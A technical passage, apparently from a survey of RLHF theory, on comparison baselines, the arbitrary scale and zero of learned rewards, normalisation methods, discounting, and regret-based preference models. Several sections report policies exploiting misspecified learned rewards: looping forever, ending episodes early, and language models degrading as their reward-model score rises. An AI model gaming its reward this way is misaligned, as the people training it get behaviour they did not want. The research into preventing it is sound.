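The interface makes this problem worse by always comparing with $\tau_0$, which came from a random policy. As the policy improves, it moves further from $\tau_0$, so comparisons become least informative when the policy is nearly good and has to choose between good options. Wang and colleagues left the exponential dependence as an open problem. They conjectured that the slope at the differences that actually occur could replace the worst slope. Researchers have achieved something close to this for logistic bandits, a related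 problem. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes an algorithm for which the worst slope affects only a part of the total loss that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Another solution is to change what responses are compared against. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that always comparing against a weak policy can slow learning. In their example, three responses have rewards of 0, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$, and the baseline policy nearly always gives the worst one. Both good responses beat it almost every time, so people's answers barely distinguish them. With probability at least 1/64, the learned policy remains measurably worse than the best one for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with $r_{\max}$. The probability and the shortfall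 are both small, but any guarantee for this scheme must still allow for exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, and for bandits they prove a bound that is polynomial in all the parameters.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) train in stages, using each stage's policy as the comparison for the next. Even a weak comparison policy lets the algorithm find one that is better by a constant amount, so after about $R_{\max}$ stages, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward difference, the policy is good enough for comparisons against it to be informative. The total number of comparisons grows as $R_{\max}^7$. Ignoring constants, this is $10^7$ at a difference of 10, which is little better than the figure in the table above. At a difference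 of 20 it is about $10^9$, compared with $2 \times 10^{17}$ for $1/\alpha^2$.

They also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Between the second and third rounds of training, its win rate against the initial model rose from 87% to 91% when both responses came from the current policy, but only to 89% when one came from the initial model. An exponential factor also remains in some regret bounds for training under a KL penalty, such as those in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026).

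Always comparing against the same fixed option has another drawback when the people comparing are also a product's users, because half of what they see never improves. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, count the quality of both options. They prove that plugging comparisons into an unmodified reward-based algorithm fails in this setting, and they give a working conversion that uses the base algorithm's internals.

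### Preferences that no reward explains

People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore also consider arbitrary preferences, where the aim is to find the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In rock-paper-scissors, it chooses each move with probability one third.

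A von Neumann winner always exists, but it doesn't always maximise reward, even when a reward exists. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the gamble is the von Neumann winner because it beats the safe action 50.5% of the time, but the safe action has the higher expected logistic reward.

To find the von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a game. Two learners act in separate copies of the task, a person compares the results, and the preferred learner gets a reward of 1 and the other 0. If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each learner can run an existing algorithm independently. The algorithm must handle rewards that an adversary may change in every episode, because each learner's reward depends on what the other does. For tasks small enough for a table, the number of episodes needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$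 grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. For larger tasks with a linear structure, their bound grows as $1/\epsilon^7$, so halving the error multiplies the episodes by 128. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) discusses another target for cyclic preferences, the Borda winner, which is the option with the highest average chance of beating the others.

### What counts as a standard algorithm

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF "may not be more difficult than standard RL", but their theorem covers only algorithms that are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy within a known number of episodes. The algorithms they use with the interface, UCBVI-BF, GOLF and OMLE, achieve this through optimism, which means they treat uncertain options as being as good as the data allow and therefore try them. PPO as commonly run explores only through the randomness of its policy and has no such guarantee, even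 with the true reward, so the theorem does not cover running it on a reward model.

Part of the proof carries over, because the accuracy of the labels doesn't depend on which algorithm requests them. PPO with the interface would receive nearly correct rewards for any trajectory it produced, and would presumably do about as well as it does with slightly noisy true rewards. But in practice PPO gets its rewards from a reward model. The usual reward model returns its best estimate for every trajectory, including those its training data doesn't cover, whereas the interface gets a measurement whenever its candidates disagree. Christiano and colleagues used their ensemble's disagreement only to choose queries, not to adjust the reward.

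Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that this difference can matter even for an algorithm that explores. They study rewards that arrive as one total per episode. If the algorithm first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore optimistically, an error in the model can keep it from collecting informative data, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value function together.

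They also identify a drawback that the interface can't remove. Most standard algorithms need a reward for each step, so people would have to compare single actions, which worked much worse than comparing clips in the 2017 robot experiments. If people compare whole trajectories instead, the base algorithm has to learn from one total reward per episode. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct two-step tasks with $k$-dimensional rewards where about $k^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough with a reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially with $k$ when only the total is available. The gap nearly disappears in tasks where a single data distribution can cover the states and actions that any policy might reach, and for these tasks they extend their guarantee to comparisons.

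There is also some experimental evidence that comparisons make training harder. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports fitting two reward models on the same recorded behaviour, one to true rewards and the other to simulated comparisons, and then training a policy on each with the same algorithm. The policy trained on the true-reward model quickly learned to score highly, but the policy trained on the comparison model had more difficulty. Each policy was scored by the reward model it trained on, so the experiment measures how hard the learned reward is to maximise, not whether it is correct.

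## The arbitrary scale and zero of a learned reward

Wang and colleagues' interface sets the zero of the reward by comparing every trajectory with a fixed trajectory, $\tau_0$. An ordinary reward model has no such reference point. The comparisons it is fitted to show which behaviour is better, but the reward it assigns to any single step could easily have been larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. The reinforcement learning algorithm then uses that reward without adjusting it.

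### What the comparisons leave open

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips have $n$ steps, adding a constant offset $c$ to the reward of every step adds $nc$ to both totals, so every offset fits the data equally well. The offset a reward model learns depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights.

Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the offset, because it would add a different total to each clip. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step, provided the noise in people's choices is exactly as assumed. But these comparisons include a single step against an empty clip, and it is hard to see how a person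 would judge that.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling every reward turns a predicted preference of 73% into 88%, so the data favour one scale. That scale depends on how consistently people answer, not on which scale suits the algorithm's settings. If people prefer one clip 73% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is 1, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, the difference is 2.9. If they always prefer it, no finite difference is large enough, and fitting keeps increasing the difference until regularisation or the end of training stops it. A simulated teacher that never makes mistakes gives error-free answers, and Skalse and colleagues show that with such answers, every positive multiple of a reward fits equally well.

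Choices made in fitting also affect the scale. When people prefer a clip 90% of the time, the plain formula gives a reward difference of 2.2, but assuming that 10% of answers are random raises it to 2.8. Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the regularisation strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, so the size of their rewards partly depended on how much the reward model overfitted. If people are no more consistent about 60-step clips than about 15-step ones, the longer clips give per-step differences a quarter as large.

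### What a change of scale does to training

If the reward model's outputs are $k$ times as large as expected, the effect on the best policy is the same as dividing the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, or the KL coefficient $\beta$, by $k$.

Multiplying the learned reward by $k$ also multiplies the advantages and the policy gradient by $k$, so each step of plain gradient ascent is $k$ times as large. Many versions of PPO divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels this factor. An entropy bonus added after the division then keeps the same weight whatever the reward's scale, but a KL penalty included in the reward does not, because the division rescales the learned reward and the penalty together and so doesn't restore their original ratio.

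A single choice between two actions shows how strong the effect can be. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the action's reward. In the 2017 experiments, the learned reward had a standard deviation of 0.05 on Atari and 1 on the robot tasks. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the two actions' rewards differ by one standard deviation, the odds in favour of the better action are $e^5$ to 1, or about 148 to 1, on the Atari scale and $e^{100}$ to 1 on the robot scale. The policy still tries the worse action about once in 150 choices on the Atari scale, but practically never on the robot scale.

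*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) likewise explains in general terms that the ratio of the entropy coefficient to the reward scale determines how much the policy explores. SAC is especially sensitive to this ratio because entropy is part of its objective at every step. In the Ant robot experiments of *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to learn when rewards were small. The reward scale was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning, and its best value differed between environments. Later versions of SAC automatically adjust the entropy coefficient to keep the entropy at a target. Multiplying the reward by $k$ then multiplies the coefficient by $k$ as well, so the policy stays the same.

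### An arbitrary zero when episodes can end

An offset is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every return. If the policy can affect when an episode ends, the offset can change the goal of the task. Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching an exit, −10 for crashing and 0 for every other step, and an episode ends at the exit, at a crash or after 200 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

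| Behaviour | True reward | +0.5 per step | −0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the exit in 50 steps | **10** | 35 | −15 |
| Crashes on the first step | −10 | −9.5 | **−10.5** |
| Wanders for 200 steps | 0 | **100** | −100 |

For any comparison of equal-length clips, all three rewards predict the same answer. But the positive offset makes wandering the best of these behaviours, and the negative offset makes crashing immediately the best.

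*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the policy reaches a goal. If the fitted reward is +1 per step instead, any optimal policy avoids the goal. In the paper's experiments on grids with variable-length episodes, rewards fitted in the usual way to either human or simulated comparisons did extremely badly unless the experimenters corrected for this problem.

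The problem was already known from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from demonstrations. One such method, GAIL, trains a network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's and rewards the policy for steps that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that such methods implicitly assign zero reward to the state after an episode ends. A common version of GAIL's reward is always positive, which encourages the policy to prolong the episode whatever the demonstrations contain, while versions that are always negative encourage it to end the episode early.

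Freire, Gleave and colleagues built two small tests for this bias in *DERAIL* (2020). In both, the policy moves from a first state to a second, where it can go back or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy avoids the third state. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so the best policy goes there as soon as it can. They trained each algorithm 15 times, mostly with default settings. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and a third did the opposite.

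Their implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. It compared clips of the same length, and because every step had the same true reward, every comparison was a tie. The reward model therefore kept its random initial values throughout training, which determined whether the policy stayed or left. Shifting the average reward to zero would not have helped, because it turns both +1 and −1 into 0.

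The usual remedy is to make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, also recommends this, and by default the library raises an error when someone tries to train a preference learner on variable-length episodes. In CartPole, a standard task that ends when a pole falls over, a learner only has to get the sign of the reward right to succeed, so success is little evidence that it has learned the task. The drawback of fixed lengths is that the policy also trains on states where the outcome is already settled, which ending episodes early would avoid.

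Another remedy is to learn a reward for the terminal state too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes how Discriminator-Actor-Critic treats the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and adds that state's discounted learned rewards to the return. Adding an offset $c$ to the reward at every step, including the endless terminal ones, then raises every return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, however early the episode ended. With $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the increase is 50. A preference learner could do the same by padding short clips with the terminal state. This removes the bias, but according to the imitation documentation, the ending still provides information about the task.

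### Ways of normalising the reward

Each common remedy removes a different part of the ambiguity:

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running normalisation to a target deviation | Average and spread over recent behaviour | The value of a given behaviour, which moves as the averages move |
| Normalising on the reference policy's responses | Average and spread at the start of training | The spread later on |
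| Tanh output | Range from −1 to 1 | Scale and offset within that range |
| Clipping | Largest and smallest reward | Scale and offset between the limits |
| Whitening each minibatch | Spread and, optionally, average in that minibatch | Whether rewards in different minibatches are comparable |
| Centring on reference responses to the same prompt | A zero for each prompt | Scale |

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the tanh bound because several reward functions can fit the same comparisons. The bound is a weak restriction, since the reward sums of two 50-step clips can still differ by almost 100, which lets the reward model express practically any preference. It also doesn't determine whether longer episodes get a higher total reward, because the model's outputs could all lie between 0.6 and 0.9, or all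 between −0.9 and −0.6.

OpenAI's 2019 code for language models, which Ziegler and colleagues used, combined two of these methods. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the procedure. The code sampled responses from the reference policy and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. It then multiplied every reward by a gain of $1/\sigma$ and added a bias of $-\mu/\sigma$, so that rewards for the reference policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It did this both before and after training the reward model.

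The code replaced the reward with −1 if a response had no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. Because normalisation had set the average reward to zero, −1 was one standard deviation below average. If the average had been −5, a reward of −1 would have been above average and would have encouraged responses without the full stop.

During PPO training, OpenAI's code also whitened the rewards in each minibatch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then added the original mean back, which it didn't do when whitening advantages. In Hugging Face's worked example, nine rewards range from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6. After whitening they range from −1.55 to 1.55, and after the mean is added back, from 0.05 to 3.15. Adding the mean back doesn't restore the original zero, because a reward of 0 in that minibatch would have become −4.6. This mattered little in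 that code because every response had the same length.

### What normalising can destroy

A language model usually gets a single learned reward at the end of its response, so an offset doesn't favour long responses over short ones. But people compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary offset. The comparisons don't determine whether a good poem should score higher than a correct sum. If the code divides all rewards by one standard deviation, the arbitrary differences between prompts increase that standard deviation, and the division shrinks the real differences between responses to the same prompt.

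Normalising within each prompt avoids this. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) reports that removing this step made results worse on automatic measures and lowered win rates as judged by two language models. Subtracting a prompt's average loses nothing that the comparisons had determined. (With a programmed reward for correct answers, the average does carry information, because it shows how difficult the prompt is.)

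Dividing by a prompt's own standard deviation discards the size of the reward differences between its responses. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 3.00 and 3.02, and two responses to another score 1 and 4. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 50.5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. After normalization, both pairs become −1 and +1, so training favors the higher-scoring response equally strongly in both cases. Prompts that the policy has mastered then count as much as those on which it still fails badly.

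*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which this kind of amplification is routine. The system adjusts the raw reward by at most about 0.01, and normalisation within a group of responses then determines how much effect the adjustments have. Adjusting one response's reward can also change the advantages of the others, even though their rewards stay the same.

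Leaving rewards unnormalised is risky when a learned score is combined with other rewards. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains a language model to design floor plans, adds a learned preference score to programmed scores for geometry and function that can't exceed 1. In three runs without normalisation, the learned score reached 28.7 on average, while geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and functional compliance at 0.76, both well below their levels with normalisation.

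The exact normalisation formula can also matter. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used a programmed reward to train a model to write reusable problem solvers. Changing only the estimate of the largest possible score used for normalisation lowered the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. One of the three runs with the new formula still reached 98.5%, while the other two ended near 56%, so the change made training less reliable.

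### Bounding and centring in language-model training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several of these methods directly. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that agreed with the labels on about 70% of test pairs. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

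$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The resulting reward is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response to a reference response. By default, it is averaged over ten reference responses, though one is enough. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes fastest when the new response and the reference are equally good.

A second language model judged the results after one pass through the data. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning and are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 1 to 10.

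| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 48% | 4.82 |
| Running minimum and maximum, rescaled to 0–1 | 67% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 71% | 5.06 |

Neither standardising nor clipping the reward stopped the policy from getting worse as its score rose. The clipping limits followed the running mean, so they probably rose with the policy's scores. The sigmoid's reference responses stay the same throughout training, so its ceiling doesn't rise with the scores.

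Centring also keeps typical responses on the steep part of a bounded reward function such as tanh. If the reward model's arbitrary zero gives typical responses a score of 4, the slope of tanh there is about 0.001, so better responses get almost no extra reward. Fu and colleagues found that centred versions of bounded functions achieved higher win rates than uncentred ones.

Some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from its scale rather than its shape. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so near the reference it shrinks reward differences to about a quarter of their size, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ from the experiments' 0.005 to 0.02. For a response that scores 5 above the reference, the slope is 0.0066, which is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.75. The sigmoid therefore acts much like a KL penalty that grows stronger as the score rises. In a separate test without the sigmoid, raising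 $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. A comparison that tuned $\beta$ for each method would show how much the shape contributes.

Fu and colleagues think that bounded rewards help mainly by making the critic easier to train. They prove a bound on the variance of the returns, but it is too loose to explain much. At their discount factor of 0.999, the bound is one million, whereas the variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Their experiments are better evidence, because the sigmoid helped PPO and A2C, which use a critic, more than it helped GRPO, which doesn't.

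They then repeated the PPO comparison on a second dataset with four language models. Without the sigmoid, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, and Gemma2-2B's declined more slowly. The sigmoid kept Llama3.1-8B's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward, so whether the reward needs a bound depends on the model.

Where the sigmoid helped, it mostly kept the policy good for longer, so it mattered less when training stopped. It did little to improve the best policy reached during training.

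## The time horizon and whether the learned number is a reward at all

Normalising a learned reward sets the scale of each step's reward, but the discount $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count when the algorithm adds them up. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. People's comparisons don't include a discount, so Christiano and colleagues kept the values that had worked with the true reward, 0.99 and 0.995.

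Comparisons of single steps can't show which discount is right. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that the sum over a one-step clip is that step's reward at any discount, so every discount fits the answers equally well. Yet changing the discount often changes the best policy.

### How praise makes a policy go in circles

The first careful work on this question used scores rather than comparisons. A trainer watched a program act and pressed one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A model learned to predict the key presses, and its predictions served as the program's reward.

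People who train programs by giving reward and punishment tend to give more reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

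Generosity causes trouble when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the rewards end too. Suppose a policy can walk in a loop that earns 0.1 a step, and reaching the goal earns 1. At a discount of 0.99, the loop is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, so the best policy circles forever. Moving the goal closer doesn't help. If the steps towards it also earn 0.1 each and it is $k$ steps away, going there beats circling by

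$$\gamma^k\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which is positive only if $\gamma$ is below 0.9. At 0.99 the trainer would have to make the goal worth more than 10, and at a discount of 1 no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. An arbitrary positive offset has the same effect, but here the trainers really did press the reward key.

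Knox and Stone first ran a learning algorithm on each of 19 reward models that people had trained on the car task, using many discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. But these people had trained a program that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different scores to one that also considered future reward.

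In a second experiment, people therefore trained a simulated robot live, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to find its way through a small grid, which took at least 19 moves. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The trainers adapted, and at 0.99 and above most of them gave more punishment than reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models they produced contained a loop with a positive total reward.

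### Short horizons and tasks that never end

One remedy is to use a low discount factor. At $\gamma = 0$ the policy takes whichever action has the highest predicted reward now, so the reward it could accumulate by looping doesn't affect its choice. Most earlier projects that used human scores chose discount factors between 0 and 0.9, whereas values below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead shrank to 13%. But with a very short horizon, the trainer has to approve or disapprove of every move, because the policy can't work out the route from the goal alone.

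The other remedy is to make the task continue. When the robot reaches the goal, it goes back to the start, and later rewards still count towards its return, so reaching the goal no longer ends its rewards. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment this way, with 20 to 23 people at each discount factor. Success was about the same at every discount factor below 1.

The far-sighted policies were also more likely to find another way to the goal when the experimenters blocked the best path after training. Of the 19 policies that had learned the task at a discount of 0.99, nine still found the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower discounts.

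These good results depended on an algorithm that could almost perfectly maximise the current reward, which is feasible with only 30 states. Algorithms for larger tasks mostly update their estimates near the agent's current state. With such an algorithm, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, and making the task continue no longer clearly helped. Knox and Stone therefore recommend a short horizon for practical applications, and long horizons with continuing tasks for research.

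Penalizing every step would also stop the circling but, like a negative offset, could lead the policy to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing. Christiano and colleagues avoided both problems by using fixed-length episodes, which may be why such high discount factors worked for them.

### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

A trainer who praises a turn towards the goal is probably praising it for where it leads, so the score already includes some future reward. The same could be true of comparisons. The usual formula assumes that people compare clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare clips by regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones.

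Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy gets from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The optimal advantage $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is zero for the best action and negative for every other. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its optimal advantages:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

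If actions have predictable results, this simplifies to the value of the first state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of the last state.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until a robot reaches its goal. In the first clip, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. But most people would surely prefer the first clip, which has a regret of 0, to the second, which has a regret of 4 because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

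The two models also treat luck differently. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but also high regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

The regret model keeps the logistic formula but also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, and that they prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad decision with a lucky one. If both assumptions hold, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best actions, even when episodes vary in length and the discount factor is unknown. This is because clips have zero regret exactly when every action in them is a best action, and no other clip ranks above them, so the ranking of clips shows which actions are best in each state.

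To test the model on people, the researchers taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each stretch of road. Removing data from people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons.

| Model of how people choose | Loss |
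|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the partial-return model. Ties lower both figures, but neither model predicts individual answers well. More convincing evidence for the regret model comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

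The regret model also learned near-optimal driving from small sets of comparisons more often than the partial-return model, although both did so with large sets. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, because without it that model's policies did worse than random driving.

### What happens when an algorithm adds up advantages

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret, an ordinary reward model fitted to their answers learns an estimate of the optimal advantage for each step. The reinforcement learning algorithm then uses this estimate as a reward and adds it up over the whole episode, although it already accounts for future rewards.

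Using a perfect estimate of the advantage as a reward gives the same best policies as the true reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the highest possible return from any state is also zero, and a policy gets it only by choosing a best action every time. This holds for any discount applied to the advantages, including $\gamma = 0$.

Such a reward is also unusually easy to learn from, because it penalizes every mistake immediately. In simulations on 100 small tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward. This could explain why some policies in the 2017 experiments did better with learned rewards than with true ones.

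The circling problem comes back when the estimate is imperfect. If the estimate is 0.1 too high for the best action at every step of some loop, following the loop forever gives a return of 10 at a discount of 0.99. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state doesn't have this problem, because raising all the estimates in a state by the same amount doesn't change which is highest.

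Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated teachers that judged by regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched the prediction based on the sign of the best available loop's total. The policy that adds up advantages never finishes if that total is positive and always finishes if it is negative. Whether this helps depends on whether the task should end.

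The mistake was usually harmless in these tests, but nobody knows how to predict the sign of the best loop. Including clips that run past the end of an episode, where every step earns zero, moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, but not all the way to zero.

One could also subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the others. In 90 small tasks, this removed every difference between the two approaches. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if people were judging by partial return after all.

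### When people misjudge what comes next

The regret model assumes that people understand the environment, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this its main weakness. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. If a learning program uses the correct grid and treats the person's choice as based on that grid too, it will infer that the person values something on the left.

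Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus the value they expect, rightly or wrongly, from its last state. Their method fits the reward and the expected value as two separate functions and passes only the reward to the reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that this reward ranks policies as the person would, provided the person's choices between clips agree with how they imagine each clip continuing. The method also recovers a suitable reward if people judge by partial return.

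*SP3O* (2026) raises the related objection that evaluators would have to know or be able to estimate the advantages. It uses a model that falls between partial return and regret and requires less knowledge of the environment.

Anticipation can also do much more damage than the results on advantages suggest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a task with three states:

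- A waiting area earns nothing, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, say 1%.
- A stepping stone costs 1 per step. The policy can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal pays a large reward, say 20, and sends the policy back to the waiting area.

The best policy always tries to move on. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose people approve of the stepping stone because it leads to the goal, so its learned reward is +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 1 a step, while completing rounds earns 21/102, or about 0.21. The policy therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible result.

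Marklund and colleagues prove that standard fitting produces this failure if people compare single moves from the same state by where they lead, and the reward model scores only states. The result that exact advantages are harmless still holds, because an advantage includes the change in value, and around a loop those changes cancel, leaving only the true rewards. Rewards attached to states don't cancel this way, so an agent that waits on the stepping stone collects reward at every step for where that state could lead.

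When both clips start from the same state, that state's value cancels out of the comparison, so people's answers can't reveal whether the reward model should subtract it. What the model learns depends partly on its inputs and on which pairs people see.

One can also teach people to follow a preference model instead of finding a model that describes them better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught some people to compare clips by partial return and others by regret. Each group's answers moved towards the model it had been taught. Teaching regret also led to better learned rewards, while teaching partial return led to comparatively poor ones.

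When people learned a method for judging clips in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in partial return carried over. The people who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused and to follow the method. Whether people judge by partial return or by regret therefore depends partly on what they are told to do, and the losses from the delivery game come from people who had received no such instruction.

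### One score at the end of a response

For two complete language model responses to the same prompt, the regret model makes the same predictions as the partial-return model. Both responses start from the same state, so the value of that state cancels, and no reward follows the end of either response, so the value of the last state is zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories in its simulations because partial-return labels on short clips don't match human judgements. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to tell which step deserved the credit.

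The discount still matters because the only learned reward arrives after the last token. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away shrinks to 0.7% of its value, so the policy learns almost nothing about how to begin a response. Discounting also favors short responses when scores are positive. From the first token, a good response that scores 5 after 500 tokens is worth 0.03, while a mediocre one that scores 1 after 50 tokens is worth 0.61. If the reward model's arbitrary zero point makes all scores negative, discounting favors longer responses instead.

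These distortions disappear at a discount of 1. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that projects use 1 because they optimise the whole response rather than its individual tokens. Fu and colleagues' experiments use 0.999, which keeps 61% of a reward 500 tokens away but only 0.7% of one 5,000 tokens away, so it would be a poor choice for long responses.

Training for conversation also involves deciding how much later turns should count. Knox and colleagues note that standard training scores each response by itself, which amounts to a discount of 0 between turns, even though the discount between tokens is 1. This choice is hard to justify if people judge a response only by what it contains, because a clarifying question, for example, contributes little by itself but may make the next answer much better. Training on single responses works best if labellers judge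 a response by where it is likely to lead, because the score is then closer to an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response each time is correct.

### Spreading the score over tokens

Researchers can treat a whole response as one action or treat every token as an action. With a discount of 1, the two descriptions are closer than they sound. The probability of a response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

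$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Multiplying both sides by the final score shows that the REINFORCE update for one large action is the same as one that gives every token the full score. The practical difference is how an algorithm divides the credit among the tokens.

Lambert describes RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. If four responses score 3, 2, 2 and 1, every token of the first gets an advantage of $3 - 5/3 \approx 1.33$. If a 500-token response has one wrong figure, training may therefore lower the probability of the other 499 tokens as well. These errors average out over many responses, but they add noise.

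PPO's critic predicts the final score after each token, so a wrong figure in the response can get its own negative advantage. PPO also applies the KL penalty at each token, so it has a reward at every token even when the reward model gives only one score for the whole response. RLOO instead sums the penalty over the response.

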